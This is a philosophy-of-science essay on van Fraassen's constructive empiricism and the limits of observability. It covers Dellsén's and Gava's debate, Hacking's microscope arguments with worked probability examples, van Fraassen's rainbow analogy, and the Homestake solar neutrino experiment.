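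André Kukla argued in 1996 that van Fraassen can't leave membership of the community so open. If the community can grow, no class of claims must always remain beyond belief, and Kukla thought constructive empiricism would collapse unless its supporters closed the community permanently. This seems too strong. Van Fraassen needs a line at any given time, and a line can separate observable things from unobservable ones even if it might later move.

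Kukla's other objection is harder to dismiss. Someone who believes only the observational part of science can find out that the humanoids are reliable, but never that they observe anything, so he has no evidence that would rationally compel him to admit them to the community. Van Fraassen doesn't think reason compels much anyway, and he can say that admitting someone is partly a decision. But then a decision about membership could change what people believe when they accept a theory about viruses, even though no one had learned anything new about viruses.

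A community of blind people who met a sighted traveller could treat the traveller's reports as the output of an unusually good instrument. Or they could accept that the traveller perceives distant mountains, and treat the reports as they treat each other's. Accepting the traveller as a fellow observer seems reasonable, even if no experiment forces them to. Hearing provides a similar example. Gava notes that human hearing normally extends to about 20,000 hertz and declines at high frequencies with age. He says that if one child could hear a sound at 22,000 hertz, the sound would be observable for everyone, including adults who could never hear it.

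But once the humanoids are members, it is harder to exclude instruments. In *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (to which Gava's article of the same name replies), Dellsén asks why a microscope should count when it is part of someone's body but not when it is a separate instrument. He thinks any answer would be arbitrary. Adam Toon goes further, proposing an "empiricism for cyborgs" in which an instrument that someone uses reliably enough can become part of that person's mind. The limits of observation would then depend partly on the person's equipment.

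Dellsén also argues that if people observe only images when they look through lenses, then someone with spectacles and someone without them observe different things when they look at the same table. Van Fraassen's rule about opening the window deals with this case, because people can observe the table without spectacles, but it doesn't deal with the humanoids. Van Fraassen could say that their microscopes belong to their bodies and that he is interested in what bodies can do. But that restates where he draws the line without giving the reason Dellsén asked for.

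### Why not stop at what people have observed

The same issue arises when empirical adequacy is compared with a more modest aim. Van Fraassen prefers empirical adequacy to truth partly because it is more modest, but in 1989 Peter Railton described an aim that is more modest still. Under manifestationalism, as he called it, science aims only for theories that are right about whatever people actually observe, past, present or future. A theory can be wrong about an observable event that no one ever observes and still meet this aim. Gava says that nobody holds this view and that philosophers mention it mainly when they discuss constructive empiricism.

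Manifestationalism is still a useful test of the argument from modesty. If modesty is a good reason to prefer constructive empiricism to realism, it seems an equally good reason to prefer manifestationalism to constructive empiricism. If it isn't, van Fraassen loses one of his reasons for rejecting realism.

Gideon Rosen defended van Fraassen in 1994 with a story about an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far. Only one patch of ground remains unexamined, and she alone has permission to dig there. She could instead destroy the site so that no one ever sees what is there. If science aims only to fit what people actually observe, destroying the site guarantees success, because her theory already fits every urn that anyone will ever see. If science aims at empirical adequacy, destroying the site gains her nothing, because her theory also has to be right about the buried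 urns, which are observable whether or not anyone digs them up. She should dig, because she may discover that she needs a better theory.

Jamin Asay and Seth Bordner object that manifestationalism is a view about the aim of science and doesn't prescribe particular investigations. Dellsén replies that it still has consequences for which actions would further that aim. That seems right, because an account that counts burning the evidence as scientific progress is mistaken even if it doesn't recommend burning it.

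Monton and van Fraassen use this result to explain their choice of aim for science. They imagine a range of possible aims, from truth about everything to truth about only what people are observing now. An account of science should be modest, which favours weaker aims, but it also has to make sense of what good scientists do, including looking for phenomena that might refute their theories. They think constructive empiricism balances these two demands.

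This partly answers Churchland, because the line now has a purpose. But the archaeologist example shows only that the aim of science must extend beyond what people actually observe, not that it should extend exactly as far as unaided human senses could reach. Someone could propose that science aims only at truth about observable things within the solar system. The archaeologist would still have a reason to dig, and the aim would be more modest than van Fraassen's. Astronomers would object that this view makes no sense of their work on distant stars. Microbiologists could object to van Fraassen's aim in a similar way, since they try to find out the truth about creatures that no one can see unaided. He can reply that their theories have to fit what appears in the microscope, but a defender of the solar system view could say the same about what appears in the telescope.

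### Whether scientists should want to observe more

Dellsén uses Rosen's reasoning against constructive empiricism in the objection about sharper senses mentioned earlier. The objection depends on a distinction between two ways a community can come to observe more. The community can admit newcomers with better senses, which Dellsén calls epistemic immigration, or its existing members can improve their own powers, which he calls epistemic upgrading.

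Suppose scientists could admit to their community beings who perceive electromagnetic fields as easily as humans see light. A realist would have no reason to refuse, because the newcomers could only help scientists learn the truth about electromagnetism. A constructive empiricist would also expect to learn from them, but admitting them would raise the standard that theories have to meet. If a theory had been right about everything observable but wrong about the fields, it would stop being empirically adequate when they joined, although neither the theory nor the fields had changed. Other things being equal, scientists who wanted successful theories would have a reason to keep the newcomers out.

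Dellsén sees no sign that scientists worry about this. If they did, he says, they would put far more effort into finding the exact limits of observability and would plan to avoid crossing them. He also thinks that keeping the newcomers out would be absurd as advice. He compares this objection to the one that utilitarianism seems to recommend taking one person's organs by force to save five others. He says he isn't sure whether the argument is a genuine problem for constructive empiricism.

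Dellsén considers the reply that a change in what is observable would start a new enterprise with its own standard of success. If the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a kind of checkmate, it would make little sense to compare success in the new game with success in the old one. Perhaps it makes equally little sense to say that a theory succeeded in the old science and fails in the new one. Dellsén answers that a chess player preparing for a tournament should think about the rules that will apply there, and that scientists should likewise care about the standard that will apply to their theories in the future.

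A constructive empiricist could also say that science has a second aim, to make more things observable. Dellsén thinks that this aim would be added only to escape the objection, and that a realist can explain it, because observing more helps scientists find out the truth. But empiricists think that people get their information about the world from experience, so they have their own reason to want to observe more.

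Gava's main reply is that people never know whether a theory is empirically adequate. Scientists can say at most that it hasn't failed yet. They would therefore be foolish to turn away newcomers, or refuse to build instruments, in order to protect a success they can't know they have. Gava compares scientists who did this to a mayor who moves a statue under a shelter because thousands of meteorites fall to Earth every year.

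This does point to a difference between the physicist and the archaeologist. The archaeologist knows that her theory fits every urn anyone has found, so under manifestationalism she can guarantee its success by destroying the site. A physicist who kept the newcomers out would have no such guarantee, because the theory might already be wrong about something that humans can see. But Dellsén doesn't need a guarantee, because when more things become observable, a theory has to be right about more, and the chance that it is right about all of them can fall but can't rise. That is true whether or not anyone knows that the theory was adequate to begin with.

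Gava also argues that realists face the same difficulty, because scientists who go on testing a theory that is already true are wasting public money. Since realists don't worry about that, he sees no reason why constructive empiricists should worry about Dellsén's risk. But the cases aren't parallel, because testing a true theory may be expensive but can't make it false, whereas enlarging the community can make an empirically adequate theory inadequate. In a footnote, Gava asks what would happen if a shift in the limits of observability instead made an inadequate theory adequate. This could happen if the whole human race lost some of its eyesight, but it would be strange for an account of science to imply that losing eyesight helps theories succeed.

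Gava's point about instruments is more effective. Suppose a theory of how hornets fly fits everything people can see with the naked eye, and a researcher then puts a hornet's wing under a powerful microscope. If the details conflict with the theory, a realist will say that the researcher has observed something new about the wing. Van Fraassen will say that the microscope has produced an image that the theory doesn't fit. Either way, the result counts against the theory. The image is an observable phenomenon, so an empirically adequate theory had to fit it even before anyone built the microscope. Constructive empiricists therefore have no reason to avoid instruments, which are the main way scientists extend what they can study.

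The risk arises only when someone's senses reveal something that no instrument reading would. A constructive empiricist could refuse to count such a person's reports as observations, but that is easier with strangers than with existing members of the community. If an operation gave a few trusted colleagues a sense that no instrument could match, the others would have to decide whether to stop counting what those colleagues perceive as observation. Dellsén's objection applies to this case, but the case is far from anything scientists now do.

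Dellsén ends by suggesting that a theory should have to be right about everything that is observable to the community at any time, including the future. This would prevent a successful theory from later becoming a failure. But what will be observable in the future depends partly on what the community decides. If it refused newcomers and improvements forever, the things they would have revealed would never become observable, and theories would never have to be right about them. Like Rosen's archaeologist, the community could make success easier by preventing anyone from looking.

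### How far the line can move

Van Fraassen is less attached to his own line than many of his critics suppose. In 2001 he wrote that he doesn't "mind very much" if readers insist that people observe things through optical microscopes, as long as they agree with him about the electron microscope. His reason is that optical microscopes reveal only a little more of the cosmos. He repeated the concession in 2008. Ian Hacking, one of his critics, had already noted in 1983 that such a change would leave van Fraassen's main philosophical position intact. Dellsén calls the placement of the line a free parameter of constructive empiricism.

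Van Fraassen still holds that some such line matters to understanding science. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who divides physical theories into a hard part and a soft part. The hard part is mostly the equations, along with an understanding of what the symbols mean in practice and which phenomena they apply to. It survives scientific revolutions. The soft part is the picture of reality that physicists use to explain why the equations work, and it changes. Van Fraassen challenges philosophers who want a distinction of this kind to say how they would draw it. The challenge is fair, but Weinberg's distinction doesn't support a line at the limits of eyesight. Weinberg is asking which parts of a theory last, and a belief about something microscopic could outlast many beliefs about things anyone can see.

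Van Fraassen put the line where he did because he regards the human body as the measuring device whose limits matter. Someone who also counts what is seen through an optical microscope as observable needs a different reason for stopping there. Otávio Bueno, who calls himself a constructive empiricist, offers one. He proposes that a person perceives a scene, with or without an instrument, if two conditions hold within the range to which the person's senses or instrument are sensitive: if the scene had been different, the person's experience would have been correspondingly different, and if the scene had been the same, the experience would have been the same. The person must also be in a position to know that the conditions hold, though this awareness may be implicit.

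Gava uses these conditions to argue that a paramecium is observable. A student who watches one under an optical microscope can follow it as it swims, move the slide, and see the image change accordingly. She can ask someone else to look, and can compare what they both see with three centuries of drawings and photographs. Filip Buekens had argued that microscopic things aren't observable, because an observer must be able to identify an object from several angles and a microscope provides only one. Gava replies that the animal turns and moves, and that the student can shift either the animal or the microscope, so she sees it from different angles. He thinks she is in the same position as someone looking at a statue.

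Van Fraassen objects that the student only postulates a fixed geometrical relation between the image and an animal, whereas someone who sees a tree reflected in water can look at both the tree and its reflection. Gava answers that the student could investigate the relation with the microscope. If van Fraassen replies that only unaided perception counts as investigation, he assumes what he set out to show. Gava's is a good answer to the claim that the student is wrong to call what she does observation. But van Fraassen can retreat to the claim that she isn't obliged to believe in the animal, which doesn't require him to prove that she fails to observe it.

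Bueno's conditions don't make everything observable. He thinks it is hard to know whether they hold for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which scientists use to make images of surfaces at the atomic scale, so he recommends agnosticism about its results. Gava expects that electrons will never be observable, whatever instruments people build. But which instruments meet the conditions depends partly on what "correspondingly" means. The streaks in a cloud chamber also change when different particles pass through it, and Gava says that a person who looks at them is making an inference. To exclude the chamber, the conditions must require that experience follow the scene in enough detail, and Bueno doesn't say how much detail is enough.

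Gava says that no one can observe a paramecium without a microscope, but gives its average length as about 0.25 millimetres, which is about eight times the minimum visible size under Muller's criterion. If Muller is right, a whole paramecium could count as observable even on van Fraassen's strict view, as a moving speck, and only its finer parts would depend on the microscope. Gava and Bueno's proposed change matters more for bacteria, which are much smaller. If people can observe bacteria through an optical microscope, then Anne, the physician who treats her patient while staying agnostic about bacteria, can no longer fully accept bacteriology without believing that they exist.

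## Hacking's case for seeing through microscopes, and van Fraassen's reply

Long before Gava, Ian Hacking made a much broader argument from the way people work with microscopes. In *Microscopes*, Hacking (1983) complains that philosophers treat the instrument as a box with a light at one end and a hole to peer through at the other. He argues that microscopists have good reasons to believe in much of what they see, and that these reasons depend very little on theory. Van Fraassen answered him in 1985, and in 2001 gave his own account of what a microscope does.

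### How a light microscope forms an image

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe, who worked for the instrument maker Carl Zeiss, explained why a microscope showing fine detail doesn't work like a strong magnifying glass, as people used to think. On the older view, light shines through a specimen, some parts absorb more of it than others, and the lenses enlarge the resulting pattern of light and dark. Abbe wanted to know what it takes to see the parallel lines on a diatom, a microscopic alga with a patterned shell, as separate lines rather than a blur.

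Light is a wave, so when it passes through closely spaced lines, part of it goes straight on and part leaves in beams at an angle. This is called diffraction, and the angle is wider when the lines are closer together. If the light strikes the lines head-on, the first diffracted beam leaves at an angle θ such that sin θ = λ/d, where λ is the wavelength and d is the distance from one line to the next. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so its first diffracted beam leaves at about 33 degrees when the lines are one micrometre apart and at about 66 degrees when they are 0.6 micrometres apart.

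Abbe realised that the lens has to collect the direct beam and at least the first diffracted beam. The image of the lines forms where these beams meet again, because their waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others. A lens that accepted light only up to 50 degrees would show the lines one micrometre apart, but the finer lines would disappear into an even brightness at any magnification. A drop of oil between the specimen and the lens helps, because light has a shorter wavelength in oil than in air. In a typical oil, the beam from the finer lines would leave at about 38 degrees, so the lens would collect it.

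Some microscopists concluded that nobody sees through a microscope in the ordinary sense. Hacking quotes a president of the Royal Microscopical Society who wrote, after Abbe, that "there is and there can be no comparison between microscopic and macroscopic vision". In a more recent textbook, E. M. Slayter allows that the image in a simple light microscope can be "the same as" the object, if the light interacts with the specimen in the way that makes larger things visible. But she says this can't be true of images made with ultraviolet light, X-rays or electrons, to which the eye doesn't respond. She describes a microscope image as a map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation.

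Abbe's discovery supports the president's conclusion less than it seems to. Diffraction also occurs at the pupil of the eye, where it helps limit the detail people can make out, so it can't alone distinguish seeing from not seeing. Van Fraassen doesn't rely on diffraction either, since his test is whether people could see the thing without the instrument. A bacterium would fail that test even if microscopes worked like magnifying glasses.

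Hacking uses Slayter's idea of a map to extend the notion of seeing. In his view, people see *with* a microscope when the image is a good map of the interactions between specimen and radiation. Such a map, once the viewer has discounted any distortions, shows parts of the specimen in their actual spatial relations. He contrasts a digitally reconstructed image of a cell with an equally accurate picture painted on the same screen from memory. Only the reconstructed image results from a physical process that runs from a source of waves through the cell to the screen. He also says that the pilot of a low-flying jet sees the terrain when looking at a display that compresses the distance ahead and exaggerates heights, although no one could see that much landscape in this way by getting out and looking.

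Hacking admits that this way of talking doesn't settle whether what people report seeing is real. Anyone who calls a map good needs some reason to think that the specimen is as the map shows it, and he looks for that reason in what microscopists do.

### Learning to see by interfering

Microscopists had to learn to distrust their instruments. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, because the lenses of the time gave blurred and coloured images in which each observer saw something different. As late as the 1860s, scientists still debated whether the globules they saw in living tissue were real. The globules turned out to be artifacts of the instrument. Most living matter is also transparent, and most of the aniline dyes that made cells visible were poisonous, so a stained cell was usually dead and might show damage from the dye.

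Hacking thinks people learn to recognise artifacts mainly by practice. "One needs theory to make a microscope", he writes, but not to use one, and he says hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. An interference-contrast microscope, for example, converts differences in how specimens slow light into differences in brightness, and it puts lopsided fringes around things. A technician can learn to ignore the fringes without knowing the optics that explains them.

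He also describes a case in which scientists kept a belief after the theory behind it changed. Heinz Post told him that scientists had taken pictures of large molecules with a field emission microscope and had at first understood the pictures as something like shadows. They later decided that the pictures resulted from diffraction, but still treated them as correct. Their confidence therefore didn't depend on one particular theory of the instrument, though it may still have been unjustified, since people can also keep a mistaken belief when the theory behind it changes. Hacking therefore needs to explain what is good about the practice that produces such confidence.

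Part of Hacking's explanation is that microscopists can interfere with what they see. He describes injecting fluid into a cell with a fine glass needle. The microscopist turns a screw on a plunger large enough to hold, and through the microscope sees the needle jerk through the cell wall and a droplet ooze from its tip. Hacking compares this with George Berkeley's eighteenth-century theory that people learn to see in three dimensions by moving around and touching things. A beginner may be unable to tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland, and learns the difference by dissecting flies.

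Kusch (2015) says in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* that van Fraassen's 1985 reply doesn't mention this argument. Kusch himself answers that only someone who already accepts realism about the image will think the microscopist observes herself manipulating tiny structures. An agnostic can instead say that a hand turned a screw, an image of a needle moved, and an image of a droplet appeared. These are regularities among things anyone can see, and a good theory of cells has to fit them.

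This description is consistent, but it leaves out what the procedure is for. Fertility clinics use a similar technique to inject a single sperm into an egg, and sometimes a child is born as a result. The technician plans each movement by thinking about where the sperm is. A constructive empiricist can say that the technician only needs to accept the theory and work within it, as the physician Anne does with bacteria. But successful interference makes it harder to regard the image as only something the microscope displays, because people use the image to bring about effects far from the microscope.

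### The argument from coincidence

Hacking's best-known argument comes from his first experience in a laboratory. A low-power electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets. Biologists call these dots dense bodies because they are dense to electrons. Biologists guessed that the dots might be important from the way they moved and changed as cells developed or became diseased. But the dots might also have been artifacts of the electron microscope.

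Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, tested this with a second instrument. He fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid whose squares are labelled with letters, and photographed them with the electron microscope. He then treated slices that had striking arrangements of dots with a fluorescent stain, and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, which records the light that a stained specimen gives off. The letters let him find the same part of the same cell in both sets of pictures. He had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but within five minutes of comparing the pictures he knew he was wrong, because the dots were in the same places in both.

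The electron microscope forms its image from electrons that pass through the specimen, whereas the fluorescence microscope uses light the specimen re-emits. Hacking says it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes repeatedly produced the same arrangement of dots even though the dots were not in the cell.

Some invented numbers show how this argument works. Suppose a researcher begins by thinking that the dots are as likely to be real as not, so the probability that they are real is 0.5. Suppose also that each microscope will show the dots with probability 0.9 if they are real and with probability 0.1 if they aren't. After one microscope has shown them, the probability that they are real is

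(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If a second microscope also shows them, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.405 / 0.41,

or about 0.99. The chance that the dots aren't real has fallen from one in ten to about one in eighty.

The result depends on the errors being independent. If the second microscope shares all of the first one's faults, it will show the dots whenever the first one does, whether or not they are real. Its agreement then adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.9. If there is an even chance that the second microscope repeats the first one's result, and its errors are otherwise independent, the probability rises only to about 0.94.

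Skaer's two microscopes relied on largely different physics but examined the same specimen. If cutting the slices or fixing them to the grid had produced the dots, both microscopes would have shown them. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the electron microscope didn't produce the dots than that the preparation didn't. Hacking doesn't claim that agreement is conclusive, and he says it doesn't establish what the dense bodies are, which is a question for biochemists. In 1947 *Life* magazine published an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist G. S. Stent later remarked that the title made no sense at the time, because biologists didn't yet understand genes well enough to say what such a picture showed.

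Kusch reports that one of van Fraassen's several replies in 1985 concerns calibration. If scientists adjusted one microscope until its output matched the other's, they would have produced the agreement themselves. This is a serious worry in general, and it corresponds to the case in which the probability stays at 0.9. But it doesn't fit Skaer's test very well. Adjusting a microscope's focus and scale doesn't determine where dots appear in a particular platelet, and Skaer was hoping that the pictures would disagree.

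Van Fraassen also suggested that the outputs might be alike simply because the input was the same. Two microscopes with similar mechanisms will produce similar images of the same specimen, even if neither image faithfully shows a tiny structure. But Hacking chose the example because the mechanisms are so different. If electrons and fluorescent light both produce a dot in the same corner of the same square, the specimen presumably has something in that corner that affects both. Hacking claims little more than that, since by "dense body" he means only something that shows up in the electron microscope without staining.

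Van Fraassen's most important reply is that Hacking's argument tacitly assumes that persistent similarities must have "a true explanation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He rejects this premise, just as he denies that the success of a theory must have an explanation. Hacking had tried to avoid the issue by writing that he wasn't explaining anything, because saying that some unknown kind of thing is responsible for the matching dots doesn't explain them. Van Fraassen can answer that Hacking still infers from the match that something was there to produce it.

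The numbers above allowed for only two possibilities, that the dots are real and that they are artifacts of the individual microscopes. Van Fraassen's reply in effect adds a third, that specimens of this kind regularly give matching images in both microscopes although nothing in them corresponds to the dots. Suppose the researcher starts by giving real dots a probability of 0.5, and artifacts and the unexplained regularity 0.25 each. After both microscopes have shown the dots, the probability of artifacts falls to less than half a per cent, while real dots rise to about 0.66 and the unexplained regularity to about 0.33. Real dots are still twice as probable as the unexplained regularity, because both predict the two images equally well.

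So agreement between instruments can rule out artifacts without ruling out the possibility van Fraassen wants to leave open, that the agreement is an unexplained regularity. How much this matters depends on how seriously someone took that possibility to begin with. Most scientists would give it almost no weight, in which case Hacking's conclusion follows. Van Fraassen needs to claim only that it can be rational not to dismiss the possibility, not that it is likely.

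Hacking had already argued in his chapter that agreement between instruments is as good a reason for belief as agreement between different views in ordinary sight. Someone who sees black patches on a road on a hot day can look at them from several positions and, if the patches stay where they are, conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage. If matching views are good enough evidence for puddles, it is hard to see why they aren't good enough for dense bodies. Van Fraassen can answer that people don't postulate puddles to explain their visual experiences. He regards "sense-data", the inner images that some philosophers thought people perceive directly, as inventions of "an armchair psychology", and says he is sure they don't exist. On his view, beliefs about the world begin with things like puddles. This explains why he treats puddles and dense bodies differently, but it doesn't show that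 the evidence for dense bodies is weaker.

### The shrunken grid

The labelled grids provide another argument. Their makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, with a letter in the corner of each square. They reduce the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result, producing a disc that is barely visible to the naked eye. A user can see the shapes and letters of the original drawing under almost any kind of microscope.

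Hacking offers this as an alternative to van Fraassen's imagined trip to Jupiter's moons. The microscopist shrinks a pattern that people have already seen. Hacking says he knows that the microscope shows the grid correctly because "we made the grid to be just that way". A dozen kinds of microscope, working on unrelated physical principles, show the same letters. He thinks anyone who doubts that the letters are on the disc would have to imagine a demon bent on deceiving microscopists.

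Van Fraassen replied that Hacking assumes what he is trying to prove. Everyone agrees that the makers started with a visible grid and carried out a procedure meant to shrink it, but an agnostic leaves open whether they succeeded in making a tiny grid. According to Kusch, van Fraassen also objected that the argument is circular. Someone who trusts the microscope because the shrinking process preserves patterns has to know that the process preserves them, and part of the evidence for this is what people see in the microscope. Hacking himself says he can check the manufacturing process with the microscope.

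The argument isn't entirely circular, because people can check part of the process without a microscope. They can reduce a drawing to half its size, or a tenth, and see with the naked eye that the letters are still there, continuing until the letters are almost too small to read. Someone who has done this has seen the process preserve patterns at every size anyone could check by eye, and has no particular reason to think it stops doing so just beyond the limit of human eyesight. This is induction, which van Fraassen rejects, so it won't persuade him. But the original complaint was that the argument assumes the microscope is accurate, and this reasoning doesn't.

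A microdot is a page of text photographed down to the size of a full stop. The sender types a message, and the recipient reads the same message through a microscope. A constructive empiricist can believe that the message received will match the message sent, and rely on this when a life depends on it, while remaining agnostic about whether there are letters on the dot.

The philosopher of science William Seager calls van Fraassen's reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying". That seems fair for the reply about the grid, which shows that a determined agnostic can resist Hacking's argument but gives no positive reason to doubt that the letters are there. Seager tries to improve van Fraassen's position by comparing work with instruments to entering a virtual reality, in which a person can act skilfully and successfully without believing that the things around them exist.

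### Windows and engines

In 2001 van Fraassen proposed thinking of microscopes as engines that create new phenomena, rather than as windows onto an invisible world. People have thought of them as windows since the seventeenth century, when Henry Power expected that microscopes would one day show the atoms of light. When someone turns on an electromagnet under a sheet of paper covered with iron filings, the filings form curved lines. A realist may describe this as a way of seeing a magnetic field. Whether or not that is right, the lines are a new pattern that anyone can see, and theories of magnetism have to fit it. Van Fraassen thinks scientists can regard a microscope image in the same way.

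Van Fraassen compares microscope images to rainbows. A rainbow doesn't behave like an object, although people talk about it as if it were one. When an observer moves, the rainbow moves against the clouds behind it, and two people standing apart see it in different places. But it isn't a private hallucination either, because people can photograph it and describe its position exactly. That position depends on where the sun, the cloud and the eye or camera are, and the rainbow always appears at an angle of about 42 degrees. Van Fraassen calls rainbows, mirages and reflections in water "public hallucinations", meaning that everyone can see them although they aren't things.

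Van Fraassen compares microscope images to rainbows because he thinks neither is an independent object. A microscope image can still be a picture of a real organism, whereas a rainbow can't be a picture of a real arch in the sky, because different observers would have to put the arch in different places. Van Fraassen agrees that microscopes are useful partly because people can treat their images as pictures of real things, but looking at an image doesn't settle whether it is one.

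People can settle that question for a reflection in water. If an observer's eyes are 1.5 metres above a still pond and a 6-metre tree stands 10 metres away on the far edge, the laws of reflection imply that the top of the tree will appear in the water 2 metres from her. A leaf floating there will cover it. She can measure the tree, place the leaf and look. She can also move and see whether the reflection shifts as it should. Van Fraassen says that checks like these justify calling the reflection a picture of the tree.

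With a paramecium, van Fraassen says, people only postulate such relations, because they can't look at the animal without the microscope. The example isn't ideal, since a person who can see a paramecium as a moving speck can check that the image moves when the speck does. Even with bacteria, people can investigate much of the geometry by pushing the slide a known distance and seeing how far the image moves, or by measuring a hair with a ruler and comparing it with its magnified image. These checks establish how the microscope magnifies things of visible size. They don't compare a bacterium with its image, so van Fraassen's contrast holds for bacteria. But applying the results to bacteria is a much smaller step than his word "postulating" suggests.

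Van Fraassen uses the example of subatomic particles to answer a realist who might say that if people *can* regard an image as a picture of a real thing, it would be perverse not to. For much of the twentieth century, educated people thought of these particles as tiny objects that endure and move about, and many experiments seemed to produce indirect images of them. Physicists then found that the number of particles needn't be definite and can differ between observers' frames of reference. In that respect particles are more like rainbows than billiard balls. The example shows that a set of images can lead people to think of objects of a certain kind when it would be better not to insist on it. It gives less reason to be agnostic about bacteria, since nobody has found that the number of bacteria on a slide depends on the observer's frame of reference.

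### What it is like to look

Paul Teller accepted in 2001 that some instruments create phenomena for people to interpret. Someone who uses a spectroscope, which spreads light into its component colours, looks at the resulting spectrum and works out what produced it. Teller thought that optical microscopes are different, because a person looking into one seems to see the paramecium itself, down to the tiny hairs on its surface, without first noticing an image and drawing a conclusion from it. He compared the claim that she sees only an image with the claim that people see only sense-data when they look at a table. Van Fraassen rejects the claim about sense-data, so Teller thought he should reject the claim about images too.

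Van Fraassen agrees that a person looking through a microscope doesn't have the experience of seeing an image. But if someone connects the microscope to a projector, people looking at the wall will say, with a little urging, that they are seeing an image. The specimen on the slide is the same, and van Fraassen sees no reason why the experience at the eyepiece should count for more than the one in front of the wall.

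He also distinguishes what happens to a person from the judgement she spontaneously makes about it. Teller looks into the microscope and immediately judges that he is seeing a paramecium, whereas someone who sees a rainbow knows better than to judge that there is an arch in the sky. The two people differ in how they respond. Whether Teller's judgement is right depends on what happens in the microscope, which he can't learn from the experience itself.

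This is a good reply to any argument that rests on the experience alone, but it doesn't support the engine view. People who watch a tree on a screen will also say they are seeing an image, and this gives nobody a reason to doubt that there is a tree. The projector shows only that the feeling of directly seeing something depends on the equipment. The reply also leaves Teller's comparison with sense-data partly unanswered. Van Fraassen says that a person who looks at a tree sees the tree, not an image that she then interprets. He needs some reason other than the experience for describing the person at the microscope differently, and his reason is that nobody can see the specimen without the instrument.

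Feser (2026), in *Van Fraassen on microscopy*, makes a point similar to Teller's. While reading van Fraassen, he looked at his bookshelf through a martini glass and through his spectacles. The martini glass distorted the books, but he was still looking at the books and not at an image in the glass. He thinks that looking at a cell through a microscope is much more like this than like looking at a tree's reflection. This is a convincing description of the experience. But the two cases still differ under van Fraassen's rule about opening the window, because Feser can see the books without the martini glass or the spectacles.

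### The 2008 version

Van Fraassen returned to microscopes in *Scientific Representation* (2008). Kusch reports that most of the chapter is identical to a section of the 2001 article, and he treats the two as stating a single position. A diagram in the book divides images into physical things such as paintings, private images such as dreams, and public hallucinations. It then divides the public hallucinations into copies of something, like reflections and shadows, and those that aren't copies, like rainbows. The microscope image appears among the copies, but in brackets, which Kusch takes to mean that van Fraassen leaves open whether it is a copy of anything.

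Feser also objects that if a microscope image is a copy, there must be an original, and that this is all a scientific realist needs. The objection would be decisive if van Fraassen had classed microscope images as copies without qualification. Because of the brackets, he claims only that they would be copies if the specimen contained what they seem to show.

Kusch also explains that van Fraassen only wants to show that it is coherent to stay neutral about whether microscopes show something real. He isn't trying to prove that they don't, or that realists are irrational. Realists and constructive empiricists agree that microscopes produce new phenomena, and van Fraassen thinks one can describe scientific work in these terms without taking a position on the rest. Judged by that aim, his replies to Hacking and Teller mostly succeed. But Hacking wanted to know what people have good reason to believe,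 and showing that it is coherent to withhold a belief doesn't show that the reasons for it are poor.

The book also takes a more relaxed view of how people talk. Monton (2009), in *Critical Notice*, a review of the book, quotes van Fraassen as saying that ordinary talk of seeing a rainbow or a paramecium doesn't imply that either is an object, as long as no one filters it "through some theory". So he no longer has to correct Gava's student when she says that she is observing a paramecium. But the student would probably not accept the comparison with a rainbow, because she means that there is an organism on the slide, and she wouldn't say that a rainbow is an object in the sky.

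## Observation as reliable information, with or without human senses

Van Fraassen and Hacking argued about a person looking into an eyepiece. Scientists also say they observe things with many instruments that have no eyepiece and produce nothing that looks like the thing under study. For example, physicists whose instrument was a tank of dry-cleaning fluid deep in a gold mine spoke of "observing the centre of the sun". Robert Nola's *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge* (1986) mentions them and describes such talk as standard in science.

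Anyone who ties observation to perception has to treat this as a loose way of speaking. In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, Shapere (1982) argued that the physicists had good reasons for speaking this way. In his view, observing an object means receiving information from it in the right way, and the human senses are only one means of doing that.

### The chlorine tank

The Sun shines because nuclear reactions in its core turn hydrogen into helium. These reactions release gamma rays, which are a form of light, and neutrinos, which are particles with no electric charge and almost no mass.

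Light from the Sun's core travels only about a millimetre before it runs into matter and sets off again in a random direction. Getting a given distance away by random steps takes roughly (distance ÷ step length)² steps. The Sun's radius is about 7 × 10¹¹ millimetres, so the light needs about 5 × 10²³ steps to get out, which take around 50,000 years at the speed of light. Matter repeatedly absorbs and re-emits the energy on the way, and the spectrum of the sunlight that leaves depends on the surface's temperature, not the core's.

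Neutrinos hardly interact with matter. Those produced in the Sun's core leave the Sun in a little over two seconds and reach the Earth about eight minutes later, so they carry nearly current information about the core. Because they interact so little, they are also very hard to detect. From the late 1960s, the chemist Raymond Davis and his colleagues tried to detect some with about 380,000 litres of tetrachloroethylene, a cleaning fluid rich in chlorine. They put the tank about 1.5 kilometres underground in the Homestake mine in South Dakota, where the rock blocked most of the cosmic rays that could produce the same effect as a neutrino.

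Very occasionally, a neutrino turns an atom of chlorine-37 into an atom of argon-37, which is radioactive and has a half-life of 35 days. Every couple of months the team flushed the tank with helium, trapped the argon, and sealed it in a small counter that gave an electrical pulse when an argon atom decayed. From the few pulses they recorded, they worked out how many argon atoms the neutrinos had produced.

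Physicists state the result in solar neutrino units, where one unit is one capture per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. Over about 25 years the team measured an average of about 2.6 units, whereas models of the Sun predicted about 8. The tank held roughly 2.2 × 10³⁰ atoms of chlorine-37, so the measured rate was about one new argon atom every two days, and the predicted rate was about three every two days.

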